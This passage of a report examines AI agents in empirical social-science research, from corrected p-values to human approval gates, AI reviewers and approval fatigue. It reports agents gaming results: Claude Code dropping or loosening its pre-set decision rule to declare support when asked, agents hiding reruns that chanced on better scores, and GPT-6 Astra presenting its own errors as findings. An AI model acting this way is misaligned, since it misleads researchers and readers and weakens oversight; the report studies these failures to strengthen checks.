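| The researcher wrote the instructions without looking at the results | The researcher reworded the prompt after a disappointing run |

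The guarantee is also approximate, because it holds in the limit, for large datasets and subsamples that are a small fraction of the whole. Sixteen of 46 countries is not a very small fraction, so the corrected value of 0.03 is best read as an estimate.

In tests where the true effects were zero, the correction removed most false positives. GPT-6-Luna had reported significant results for 98% of the invented employment datasets, and the correction reduced this to 5.1%. On data from three real studies with a fake treatment, it reduced the rate from 97.1% to 5.9%.

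Correcting a p-value this way requires many replays, though. The first of those results took 640 for each dataset, and for 19 of the 99 usable datasets the agent never chose the original analysis again, so there was nothing to estimate. The correction also misses real effects. When the economists made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test gave a significant result 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test of employment fixed in advance. A researcher who already knows which effect to test should therefore register the test instead of relying on a correction afterwards.

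### Who should choose, and when

Agents are well suited to listing the defensible options and running every combination. This costs less than a textbook, and other agents or people can check the code. Because each model tends towards certain choices, the researcher should use models from more than one company and add any options the models missed. The researcher should also review which options an agent has ruled out. In the finance study, an agent sometimes excluded a choice used in the original paper. Restoring those choices raised average support for the claims only from 23% to 26%, but it could matter much more for a single paper.

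It isn't safe to let an agent choose an analysis by itself after it has seen the results. Even the most restrained agent in the employment test reported a significant effect for more than half of the datasets that contained none, and reviewers who read only the chosen analysis are unlikely to notice. Having a person choose at the same point would not solve the problem, because people also prefer striking results, and the strength of that preference can't be measured by running the same researcher a thousand times, as it can with an agent.

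The researcher should choose the main analysis before any estimates exist, and should base the choice on the research question. Someone who wants to know whether living among many immigrants weakens support for social policy should use the stock of immigrants, while someone interested in the effect of rapid change should use the flow. The agent can then run both, along with the other defensible analyses, and the paper can report those results alongside the main one. A researcher who has already seen the estimates can no longer choose independently of them, so the paper should present the whole range of results and leave the test of any one of them to new data.

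## Drawing conclusions from the estimates

Once an agent has run the chosen analysis, someone has to work out what the numbers mean. That takes several decisions, which often end up in the same paragraph of a paper:

| Step | In the immigration study |
|---|---|
| Apply a decision rule | Do these estimates count as support for the hypothesis? |
| Judge size and importance | How large a fall in support would matter? |
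| Decide where the result applies | Does a result from rich democracies hold for Poland? |
| Choose causal or descriptive wording | Does immigration reduce support, or is support just lower where there are more immigrants? |
| Draft the text | Which result comes first, and how much space do the exceptions get? |

Agents can do all five. The best evidence is about the first and comes from the project in which Claude Code and Codex designed their own tests of the immigration question.

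### Twenty runs of each agent

Alizadeh and colleagues distinguish a design layer, which covers choices such as the measures, sample and statistical model, from a verdict layer, where someone turns the estimates into a claim. They welcome variety in the design layer because it covers more of the defensible analyses, but they want discipline in the verdict layer because an analyst with many estimates and no fixed rule can choose a conclusion.

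Claude Code ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5. Each completed twenty runs under each of three sets of instructions. In every run, the agent wrote a plan before analysing anything, carried it out, and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. The default instructions stated no belief and asked for no particular result. The team compared these default runs with 20 of the 73 human teams, drawn at random:

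| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Confidence interval includes zero | 59% | 77% | 61% |
| Negative and significant | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Positive and significant | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Choices that two analyses from the same group typically share | 45% | 45% | 70% |

The agents did not all settle on one standard analysis, and none of their analyses exactly matched a human one. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams' diversity and Claude Code exceeded it. That is true of the number of analyses, but it overstates Codex's diversity, because its analyses resembled each other much more than the human ones did.

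The agents also used a narrower range of countries. More than a quarter of the human analyses included at least three Eastern European countries, compared with 9% of Claude Code's and 4% of Codex's. But 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with one country left out at a time, a check that was in none of the human plans.

### A stated belief and a request for support

The second set of instructions began by telling the agent it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate barely changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The number of verdicts that the hypothesis was supported rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but these increases could easily be due to chance.

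The methods seemed to change more. Claude Code added countries such as Italy and used fewer controls, while Codex more often controlled for stable differences between countries and changes common to all of them. Alizadeh and colleagues take this to mean that the belief changed the methods but not the results. However, none of the individual changes was statistically detectable, so the evidence that the belief affected the methods is also weak.

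In the third set, the agent was asked to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support. Claude Code's share of negative, significant estimates rose from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error, but it judged the hypothesis supported 18 times out of 20, up from 2. Codex's share rose from 23% to 25%, and it judged the hypothesis supported 5 times, up from 3.

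Claude Code was doing what the user asked, but the task's standing rules prohibited it from tuning results and required it to carry out its plan as written. It could have pointed out the conflict. We don't know whether people would have behaved better, because nobody gave the human teams such an instruction.

*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes how the agents tested by Asher and colleagues treated direct requests for significant results as misconduct and refused them, but searched for such results when the request presented the search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The more respectable wording may have helped get the agents to comply.

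### How an agent can leave out its own rule

Suppose an agent writes in its plan that it will consider the hypothesis supported only if at least four of the six outcomes have negative, significant estimates. Only two do, jobs and housing, so the agent should conclude that the hypothesis is not supported. Instead, it writes that immigration significantly reduces support for job guarantees and housing aid, and that the hypothesis is therefore supported. Both estimates are real, and a reader who never opens the plan will see nothing wrong.

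Alizadeh and colleagues call this rule omission. Under the default instructions, 10 of Claude Code's 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan. When Claude Code was asked for support, only 2 did. The number of plans with a rule to quote also fell, from 11 to 8.

A missing rule in the plan can't be the whole explanation, though. When the user asked for support, 12 plans had no rule and 8 had one, so at least 6 of the 18 support verdicts came from runs with a rule. Under the default instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. A rule in the plan therefore gave little protection once the user had asked for a particular answer.

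In three runs, Claude Code loosened the standard instead of dropping it. In one, it made up a rule after seeing the results, declaring support because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the expected direction.

A multiverse analysis would not have caught any of this, because the estimates had hardly changed. Someone has to compare the written conclusion with the plan.

### Why beliefs mattered in one experiment and not in another

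Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief was enough to push agents' reported estimates apart, on the same question and with surveys from the same programme. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Statement of the belief | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One opening sentence |
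| Comparison | Pro-immigration against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated belief |
| Procedure | Ten rounds, with results visible between them | One plan, written before any results |
| Estimate used | The one each agent chose from 100 | The average of all estimates in a run |

The last difference probably explains a lot, because averaging over every model leaves much less room for selection than reporting a single estimate.

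The number of rounds also seems to matter. Miao and colleagues' agents read their beliefs at the start, but the gap appeared only once they could react to results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any results.

The prompts also differed in what they allowed agents to do. Miao and colleagues told their agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were "most credible and important", which an agent could read as permission to select findings. They also compared two opposing camps, and we expect a wider gap between opposing camps than between one camp and a neutral group.

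The model matters too, since the effect disappeared when Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models. But Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with GPT-5.4, only one version before the GPT-5.5 that Codex used. The behavior could have changed suddenly between those versions, but the differences in procedure seem more likely to explain Codex's stability.

It is unclear why Alizadeh and colleagues' agents barely favoured the stated belief, since they also had to reduce many estimates to a single verdict and so had room to do so. Perhaps a verdict on six outcomes is harder to bias than the choice of one estimate, or perhaps twenty runs were too few to reveal a modest effect. Testing these explanations would require keeping the model the same and changing one feature of the procedure at a time. Meanwhile, researchers can easily avoid the problem by leaving their opinions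 out of the prompt.

### Changing the facts and changing the tone

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In a statistical report, it can change the conclusion itself or only the tone. To separate the two, Balani and Panda gave an unnamed model four invented summaries of results:

- a real effect
- an apparent effect that disappeared once the analysis controlled for a confounder
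- a null result from a study large enough to be informative
- a null result from a study too small to settle anything

Each prompt was a request for a neutral description, an honest assessment, harsh criticism, or the strongest positive case. Another language model compared each of the 480 responses with the correct interpretation. In the table, the first figure is the share of responses with a wrong conclusion, and the second is the share with a distorted tone.

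| Results | Neutral request | Harsh criticism | Positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% / 0% | 97% / 100% | 3% / 47% |
| Confounded effect | 0% / 7% | 0% / 83% | 0% / 13% |
| Informative null | 0% / 0% | 7% / 100% | 0% / 90% |
| Null from a small study | 3% / 3% | 70% / 100% | 100% / 97% |

When asked for a positive case, the model mostly declined to claim an effect, so the 100% does not mean that it invented effects. But it then described the result as a clean null, although the study was too small to rule an effect out. Moving from "mostly fail to support" to "does not undermine" in the immigration study risks the same mistake.

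Asking for harsh criticism was also an unreliable precaution, because it led the model to doubt a real and consistent effect for reasons such as the sample size. A researcher who wants criticism should ask for it separately from the report and treat it as a list of points to check.

Each row comes from repeated responses to a single summary, so the percentages are less general than they look. Balani and Panda also write that the confounded data prevented changes in both facts and tone, but harsh criticism changed the tone of 83% of those responses. Asking for an honest assessment produced no clear improvement over asking for a neutral description. With the small study, the honest assessment was wrong in 4 of 30 responses and the neutral description in 1.

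### Deciding what to emphasise

A draft can contain only true sentences and still mislead if it emphasises the wrong ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work its own staff do, which includes drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November 2026 round met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to review its own draft is unlikely to solve the problem.

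A technical fault can end up reported as a finding. In the previous round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that Astra then presented these failures as a key result about the models' abilities. The equivalent in the immigration study would be to lose most of the Spanish respondents through a faulty join and then report the missing data as a surprising lack of opinions in Spain.

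Agents also leave out things that would make their results look worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a better way of training AI. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups, though not directly untrue, left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. This was machine-learning research, but a social scientist's agent could just as easily omit failed specifications.

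Agents can be more careful when others can check their work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which agents shared their studies on a common server and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. A similar ledger would let a social scientist trace every number in a draft to its source, but it wouldn't show whether the draft emphasises the right ones.

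Simple papers need less attention than complicated ones. *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts* (Xi, 2026) summarises a test of a platform that guided language models from data to a finished paper. The platform worked reliably for simple analyses, but human intervention was still essential for more complex data.

Null results may need particular attention. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis when generating research ideas. An analysis of 39 million papers also found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT's release. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, but a researcher with a null result should check that the agent hasn't played it down in favour of a minor positive one.

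### Letting code apply the rule

The most direct protection against rule omission is for the researcher to write the rule into a short script before the analysis. When the estimates are ready, the script counts those that qualify and puts the rule and the conclusion into the paper. The agent drafts the rest of the text but can't edit that passage.

Alizadeh and colleagues favour committing to a rule in advance, but they did not test a script of this kind. Such a script would at least stop the agent from deciding the verdict. The researcher would still have to check that the abstract and discussion agree with the verdict, since an agent could leave the sentence stating it unchanged and make the findings sound more exciting in the surrounding text.

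A fixed rule can also be bad. Suppose immigration affects none of the six outcomes and the tests are independent. Each estimate then has a 2.5% chance of being both negative and significant. A rule that requires only one such estimate gives a false verdict of support about 14% of the time (1 − 0.975⁶), while a rule that requires four does so about six times in a million.

Suppose immigration reduces support on all six outcomes, and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Under the one-of-six rule, a researcher would find support for the hypothesis 98% of the time, compared with 34% under the four-of-six rule. The real probabilities would differ because the same people answer all six questions, so the tests aren't independent. An agent can calculate those probabilities for any proposed rule, and the researcher can then decide which error is worse.

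The agent shouldn't choose the rule for drawing a conclusion from the estimates if the user has a preferred answer. By default, 1 of 20 Codex runs used a rule that accepted a significant negative estimate for either the stock or the flow of immigrants. When Codex was asked to look for support, 5 of 20 runs used such a rule.

### Size, scope and policy

A rule that counts only significant estimates ignores their size. In the invented estimate from the start of the report, support falls by 0.02 standard deviations for each one-point rise in immigration, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.01. The interval includes zero, so the estimate doesn't count as support for the hypothesis. But Spain's foreign-born share rose by about eight points in the decade to 2006. If the effect is the same for every point, the interval for that rise runs from a fall of 0.40 standard deviations to a rise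 of 0.08. "Lack of support" is accurate here, but the same label would apply to an estimate precise enough to rule out any effect worth discussing.

A better rule uses the smallest fall that would matter. If the researcher sets this at 0.01 standard deviations per point, the script can choose among three verdicts:

| 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Entirely below −0.01 | Immigration goes with a fall large enough to matter |
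| Entirely above −0.01 | Any fall is too small to matter |
| Includes −0.01 | The data cannot settle the question |

The invented estimate gets the third verdict. An agent can work out what a threshold of 0.01 would mean for Spain or Sweden, but nobody can tell from the data how much lost support should cause concern. The researcher has to decide that, ideally before seeing the estimates, and explain the choice to readers.

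None of the agents' default analyses included Poland or Hungary, so their verdicts are not direct evidence about either country. An agent can easily add the countries and years covered to every general claim in a draft. But extending a claim to Poland requires an argument that Polish opinion would respond similarly, and someone who knows Polish politics should judge that argument.

Causal wording is easier to delegate because it follows from the identification strategy. If the researcher can defend the comparison between regions with and without refugee centres, they can write that the centres raised support for benefits by 3 percentage points. Otherwise, they should write only that support rose by 3 percentage points more in the regions that opened centres. An agent can search the draft for words such as "raised", "reduces" and "undermines" and flag any that the design doesn't justify.

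Drawing policy conclusions from the estimates requires evidence from outside the dataset. Even a large, well-established effect on public opinion would not prove that immigration shrinks the welfare state, because governments don't always follow opinion and immigration can also affect the welfare state through budgets and party politics. An agent can collect studies of these other routes and draft a discussion of them. The researcher should then remove any recommendation that depends on a link that none of those studies tested.

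## Placing human approval points in an automated study

A researcher who wants to keep certain decisions needs a way to stop the agent from making them first. A human gate is a point where the system cannot continue until a person approves its work. Gates take researchers' time, so someone has to decide how many to have, where to put them and what to check at each.

The most direct test of gates in social science is an experiment on HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), a system that turns a dataset into an economics paper. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared it with a version that never stops for approval. (This is Weilong Zhang of Cambridge, the third Zhang in this report.)

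### Eight agents and three gates

HLER's eight agents work in order, and a coordinating program records what each one produces:

| Agent | Job | Gate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data audit | List the variables in the dataset | |
| Data profiling | Summarise them and find missing values | |
| Question generation | Propose research questions | Choose the question |
| Data construction | Build the sample | |
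| Identification assessment | Assess the identification strategy | Approve the strategy |
| Estimation | Calculate the effects | |
| Drafting | Write the paper | |
| Review | Criticise the draft and request changes | Decide whether to publish |

The agents that build the sample and estimate the effects run fixed R code, so the same inputs always give the same numbers. A language model proposes questions, criticises the identification strategy and interprets the results.

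Some of HLER's safeguards do not require a human. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier version with only the question and publication gates. When the question agent had the data audit and profile, 87% of its proposals were feasible, compared with 41% when it had only the dataset's name and a broad topic.

The question and identification gates come before anyone can see the final estimates, so the approver can't choose a question or design based on its result. This works like preregistration, except that the software enforces it. The publication gate comes after the results, so an approver could still favour striking findings over null ones.

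### Dividing a researcher's attention

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how much attention a gate deserves. A researcher has one unit of attention for each block of work, such as identification, and divides it between a gate for that block and general oversight of the project. The best share for the gate is:

λ = (1/ψA) · ln(χ·n·ψA/ψZ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Share of attention that goes to the gate, from 0 to 1 |
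| n | Number of candidate outputs the agent generates for the block |
| χ | How tightly the quality of those candidates clusters (a higher value means they are more alike) |
| ψA | How much a unit of attention achieves at the gate |
| ψZ | How much a unit of attention achieves in general oversight |
| ln | The natural logarithm |

The formula comes from an assumption about the quality of the finished work, Q:

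ln Q = constant + ψZ(1 − λ) − χ·n·e^(−ψA·λ)

The middle term is the benefit of general oversight. The last term is the "coordination burden" of sorting through the candidates and fitting them into the study. Attention at the gate reduces this burden. At the best λ, the gain from moving a little more attention to the gate equals the resulting loss in general oversight.

Suppose χ = 2, n = 5, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 6. Then χ·n·ψA/ψZ is 5, and λ = ln 5 ÷ 3, or about 0.54. The researcher should spend slightly more than half of the available attention at the gate. Comparing this with the two extremes shows why:

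| Share at the gate | Benefit of general oversight | Coordination burden | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | −4.0 |
| 0.54 | 2.8 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the agent generates only one candidate, χ·n·ψA/ψZ falls to 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the gate should get no attention, and the block should run automatically. The block should also run automatically when χ·n·ψA is smaller than ψZ, because the formula then gives a negative share.

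These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Attention at the gate is assumed to have diminishing returns, while general oversight has none in ln Q, which is why the best answer can be a mixture of the two. The burden is also assumed to grow in proportion to χ, so the optimal amount of gatekeeping rises when candidates are more alike. One could just as easily assume the opposite, since choosing among near-identical candidates matters less.

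The model has no veto either. Its gate makes work fit together better, whereas an approver in HLER can stop a study altogether.

The language model's familiarity with the material affects quality but drops out of the formula, so the formula doesn't assign more attention to unfamiliar data. Zhu and colleagues add a minimum standard that a study must reach in order to predict that gates help most with such data. They reason that work on unfamiliar data is more likely to fall just short of the standard, where a gate could bring it up to that level. But work that fell far enough short would fail with or without a gate.

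Nobody has measured ψA or ψZ, and the experiment turned the gates on or off without varying how much attention they received. The formula can therefore help a researcher think about the trade-off, but not plan a working week.

### What the experiment found

The main experiment had 200 runs, with 25 gated and 25 ungated runs on each of four datasets. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared. In the ungated version, the model also wrote its own code to build the sample and estimate effects, and moved from one stage to the next without approval.

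Three experts judged whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification was credible, and whether the text matched the results. By majority vote, they found at least one critical failure in 72% of ungated runs and 16% of gated runs.

| Dataset | Ungated failures | Gated failures | PubMed search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 64% | 12% | 18,601 |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 72% | 16% | 15,772 |
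| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 64% | 20% | 5,175 |
| Population registers from Liaoning, about 1749–1909 | 88% | 16% | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues used the number of PubMed (a biomedical research database) results for each dataset as a rough measure of how familiar a language model would be with it. The gates and fixed code helped most with the most obscure dataset, the Liaoning registers, as predicted. But they helped least with the second most obscure, the retirement survey, so the overall pattern only weakly supports the prediction.

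The experts also recorded the most serious problem in each failed run:

| Most serious problem | Ungated runs | Gated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Question the data cannot answer | 17 | 4 |
| Data processing or code | 1 | 1 |
| Identification | 15 | 5 |
| Invented references or facts | 21 | 3 |
| Text that does not match the results | 18 | 3 |

The two versions differ in both their gates and their code, so these figures can't show how much the gates contributed. Zhu and colleagues separated the two features in another 80 runs, 20 for each combination, using the nutrition and retirement surveys. The failure rates were:

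| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Removing both the gates and the fixed code raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, more than the sum of the increases from removing each one alone (15 and 25 points). Zhu and colleagues take this as a hint that the two features reinforce each other, but 20 runs per condition are too few to establish it.

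Averaged across the table, fixed code lowered the failure rate from 57.5% to 27.5%, and human approval gates lowered it from 52.5% to 32.5%. Differences this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time for fixed code and 12% for gates. The evidence is therefore stronger for fixed code than for gates, which provide the human attention mentioned in the paper's title.

It is unclear why fixed code helps so much, since data and coding errors were the main problem in only one ungated run. Fixed code may reduce mismatches between text and numbers, or some runs that the experts classified under a more serious problem may also have had coding errors.

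### Two studies of health insurance

One gated run tested whether a Chinese insurance scheme for rural residents reduced inflammation. It compared rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began in 2006. The question was sensible and a blood test measured the outcome, so the study passed the question gate.

At the identification stage, HLER's code showed that the two groups had already been diverging before 2006, which violates the parallel trends assumption. The difference was four standard errors from zero. The study continued anyway, and early drafts played down the problem and restricted the sample to try to fix it. Repeated AI review eventually made the problem explicit, and the human investigator refused to approve the study at the publication gate.

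The gates prevented a bad paper, but the one designed to catch this problem evidently let the study through. Zhu and colleagues do not explain why the study went on to drafting despite such a clear warning. A rule that halts a study when this test fails would have stopped it earlier and left the person to decide only whether an exception was justified.

The other study examined whether insurance for urban employees makes older people use more outpatient care. It used machine learning to control for many factors and compared each person with themselves over time. But people tended to join the scheme around retirement, and some retire because their health is getting worse, so their use of care might have risen even without the insurance.

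Early drafts claimed that insurance increased the use of care. After several rounds of review, the final version described only an association and toned down its policy claims. Zhu and colleagues credit the system's review process for these changes and mention no human decision. Someone who knew how employees join the scheme could have raised the problem at the identification gate, before the system estimated anything.

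### Counting a stopped study as a success

When a person refuses to publish a gated study because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues count the run as a success. This makes sense for measuring how many bad papers get published. But a gate that rejected every study would have a failure rate of zero, so we also need to know how many good studies the system produces.

The experts' verdicts on identification are a better guide. They judged the strategy not credible in 69% of ungated runs and 35% of gated runs. By this measure, gates and fixed code together roughly halved the rate of bad designs, a large improvement but much smaller than the fall from 72% to 16%.

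Of the 100 gated runs, 35 had weak identification, but only 16 of the 100 counted as failures, so at least 19 runs with weak identification were not counted. People presumably stopped most of these, though some may have avoided being counted through rewording, as the employee-insurance study perhaps did. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many runs people stopped. If it was at least 19, the 16 failures came from at most 81 approved papers, so about a fifth or more of the approved papers had a critical defect.

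The experts were not supposed to know which version had produced each study. But only a gated run could end with a refusal to publish, so they could easily have guessed the version in those cases.

### Who decided at the gates

The paper's title credits human oversight, and its account of the rural-insurance study describes a "human PI" (principal investigator) declining to approve it. But the methods section also refers to "gate-specific approval agents", which had their own prompts and were active only in the gated version. These agents are not among the eight in HLER's description.

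Zhu and colleagues do not explain in the methods or appendices how the approval agents and the investigator shared the work. An agent may have prepared a recommendation for a person to confirm, or agents may have made some decisions by themselves. The main experiment and the ablation included 140 gated runs, with up to 420 gate decisions. Zhu and colleagues do not report who made these decisions, how long they took or how often the person overruled the system, and they acknowledge that they did not study the approvers' behaviour.

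A person clearly made the decision in at least one case. In the other cases, the experiment is good evidence that stopping to check a study helps, but weaker evidence that the checker has to be human. Zhu and Wang state that a human researcher chose the question in each of 14 runs of the earlier version of HLER, but they did not test what would have happened without that choice.

Zhu and colleagues also used only one model, which limits the result. They expect other models to show a similar pattern with different failure rates. Invented references were the most common problem in ungated runs, and a newer model would probably produce fewer of them. But it still couldn't identify an effect if the data lacked the necessary information.

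### More gates are not always better

A run of HLER costs about a dollar and takes less than half an hour, so human attention is by far its scarcest input. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, tested where to spend it. Their system takes a machine-learning idea through 23 steps to a finished paper. They ran it on ten topics with seven schedules of guidance, which they had scripted in advance:

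| When guidance came | Steps covered | Valid papers | Papers rated acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| At literature screening, design and the final check | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Only before the experiment | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Only after the experiment | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| At six chosen points before and after | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| At each boundary between phases | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| At every step | 23 | 10 | 5 |

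Guidance at six points did better than guidance at all 23, where most of the interventions were simple approvals. This suggests that what a person contributes matters more than how often they approve. However, the experiment covered only ten topics, too few for a precise ranking, and it couldn't measure fatigue because no live researcher took part.

On one topic, the system compared eight ways of testing a model and got exactly zero for all of them. An automatic check passed the paper because the code had really produced those zeros. In the guided run, the script included an instruction to check whether the methods gave different results, and the final paper contained a meaningful comparison. An approver of the immigration study could similarly ask whether the sample contains enough change in immigration to detect an effect.

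Human approval points may add little when a run is already going well. In a small test of another system, *PaperClaw* (2026) reports that a fully automatic paper and a human-guided one both scored 7.0 out of 10, while an automatic draft that had stalled without results scored 3.0. The papers covered different topics, so this is only weak evidence that people should focus on runs that are in trouble.

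### AI reviewers as approvers

When human attention is scarce, another AI system could approve the work. AI reviewers are already good at finding errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 of them, for about 30 cents per paper, and all the systems together found 93. *PRISM* (2026) reports that one AI system found 64% of the critical flaws in a pooled list, compared with 31% for human reviews.

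In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts judged that GPT-5.2's reviews matched or beat the best human reviewer's on 48.6% of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did, but more of the AI reviewers' points were wrong.

A human approver has to notice when a study leaves out an obvious control variable or never explains why some regions received a policy, because AI reviewers can miss such omissions. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about advance registration and about whether the researchers had reported every measure, and no system flagged their absence.

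*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda et al., 2026) found a similar division of strengths in reviews of 72 student projects. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model used in HLER, caught code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing, which human reviewers had missed. But all four versions of the AI reviewer missed 271 problems that people had raised, more than half of which concerned the interpretation of results or the logic of the argument. More detailed instructions changed which problems the agents found but did not remove this weakness.

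AI approvers may also be too generous. AI reviewers gave three papers produced by *NORA* (2026), a system for spatial data science, an average score of 7.73 out of 10, while human experts gave them 6.01. The experts' lowest marks were for rigour. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better at judging research ideas for *InsightPro* (2026). It agreed with experts about as well as they agreed with each other, except on soundness, which is what an approver at an identification gate has to judge.

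Adding more AI reviewers helps with finding errors but much less with voting on whether to approve. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The models made many of the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The number of independent votes they were worth was therefore:

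9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. The models and the task are quite different from current research agents, but the same reasoning applies. A list of possible errors improves if any one reviewer finds an error the others missed, while a vote improves only if the reviewers make different mistakes. A researcher should pool the objections of several AI reviewers and treat their unanimous approval with caution.

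*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of an AI system in the investigator's place. Senior researchers had supervised agents on 26 scientific projects and corrected their plans. For 248 of these corrections, five models had to choose between the agent's original plan and the corrected one. With the project's files available, four of the five chose the corrected plan less than half the time. The best score in any setting was 63.5%, compared with 73.4% for researchers who were new to the projects.

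The team kept mostly decisions that models disagreed on, so these scores don't measure how well models judge research in general. None of the projects was in social science. Even so, the models did worse when they could read the project's files, averaging 39.2% at the standard setting, compared with 55.8% when they saw only the two plans. The files contained the original agent's mistaken explanations, which the models sometimes accepted. At an approval point, an AI reviewer should therefore see the data and the proposed design before it reads another agent's reasons for them.

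### Sampling and costly mistakes

A person can also check a random sample of decisions. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which describes a platform for brain-imaging research, reports such a check on 272 verdicts by AI judges, a fifth of the total. The human and AI verdicts matched in 96% of cases, and none of the disagreements reversed a verdict from supported to unsupported or vice versa.

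Checking a random sample works well for tasks with thousands of similar decisions, such as labelling survey comments. It is a poor substitute for human approval of each study's design, and a researcher with only one study has nothing to sample. If 16 of 100 finished studies have critical defects, checking 20 at random will catch about three on average. That is enough to reveal a problem with the system, but about 13 defective studies will still get through.

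Another option is to require approval only when a mistake would have serious consequences. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. In social science, obvious candidates for approval are paying for a survey, sending confidential data to another company and submitting a paper.

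The choice of design also belongs on that list, because once researchers have seen the estimates, they can't go back and choose a design without knowing the results. The identification gate is therefore worth keeping even when the calculation takes almost no time or compute.

Relying on the agent's own uncertainty is riskier. SmartPause, a feature built by Liu and colleagues, asks for human input when the system is unsure and pauses less often at stages where the researcher usually approves. In the rural-insurance study, early drafts presented a serious flaw as a minor one, and a system that makes such a mistake may never ask for help. An approver who clicks through requests without reading them would also lead SmartPause to pause less often.

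### When approval becomes routine

People sometimes approve an agent's requests without reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. Another 31 involved requests that didn't explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

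*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this approval fatigue with two older findings. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view. Both are likely at an approval point in a study, where an agent presents a well-written design and gives reasons for it.

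Better models could make this worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a weak design in more than two-thirds of ungated runs, so anyone checking its work had good reason to stay alert. If a newer model produces one weak design in 20, an approver may see 19 good ones in a row and stop looking closely. HLER's results may therefore overstate what the same gates would achieve with a better model, both because approvers may be less attentive and because they would have fewer mistakes to catch.

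According to Zheng and colleagues, approval is real only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. Without those powers, an approval point risks becoming "ceremonial". A separate problem is that an approver may have these powers but lack the skill to use them.

A gate can be designed to discourage people from approving out of habit. To avoid anchoring on the agent's account, the approver can write down why the treated group received the treatment before reading it. The request for approval should put the strongest objection and any failed test at the top, which might have stopped the rural-insurance study sooner. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating approvers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. A laboratory that runs many automated studies could also test its approvers by including a design with an obvious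 flaw every few weeks. If an approver accepts the flawed design, the laboratory should reduce the number of approvals or change how it presents them before relying on the gate again.

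## What delegation does to researchers' output, skills and ability to check

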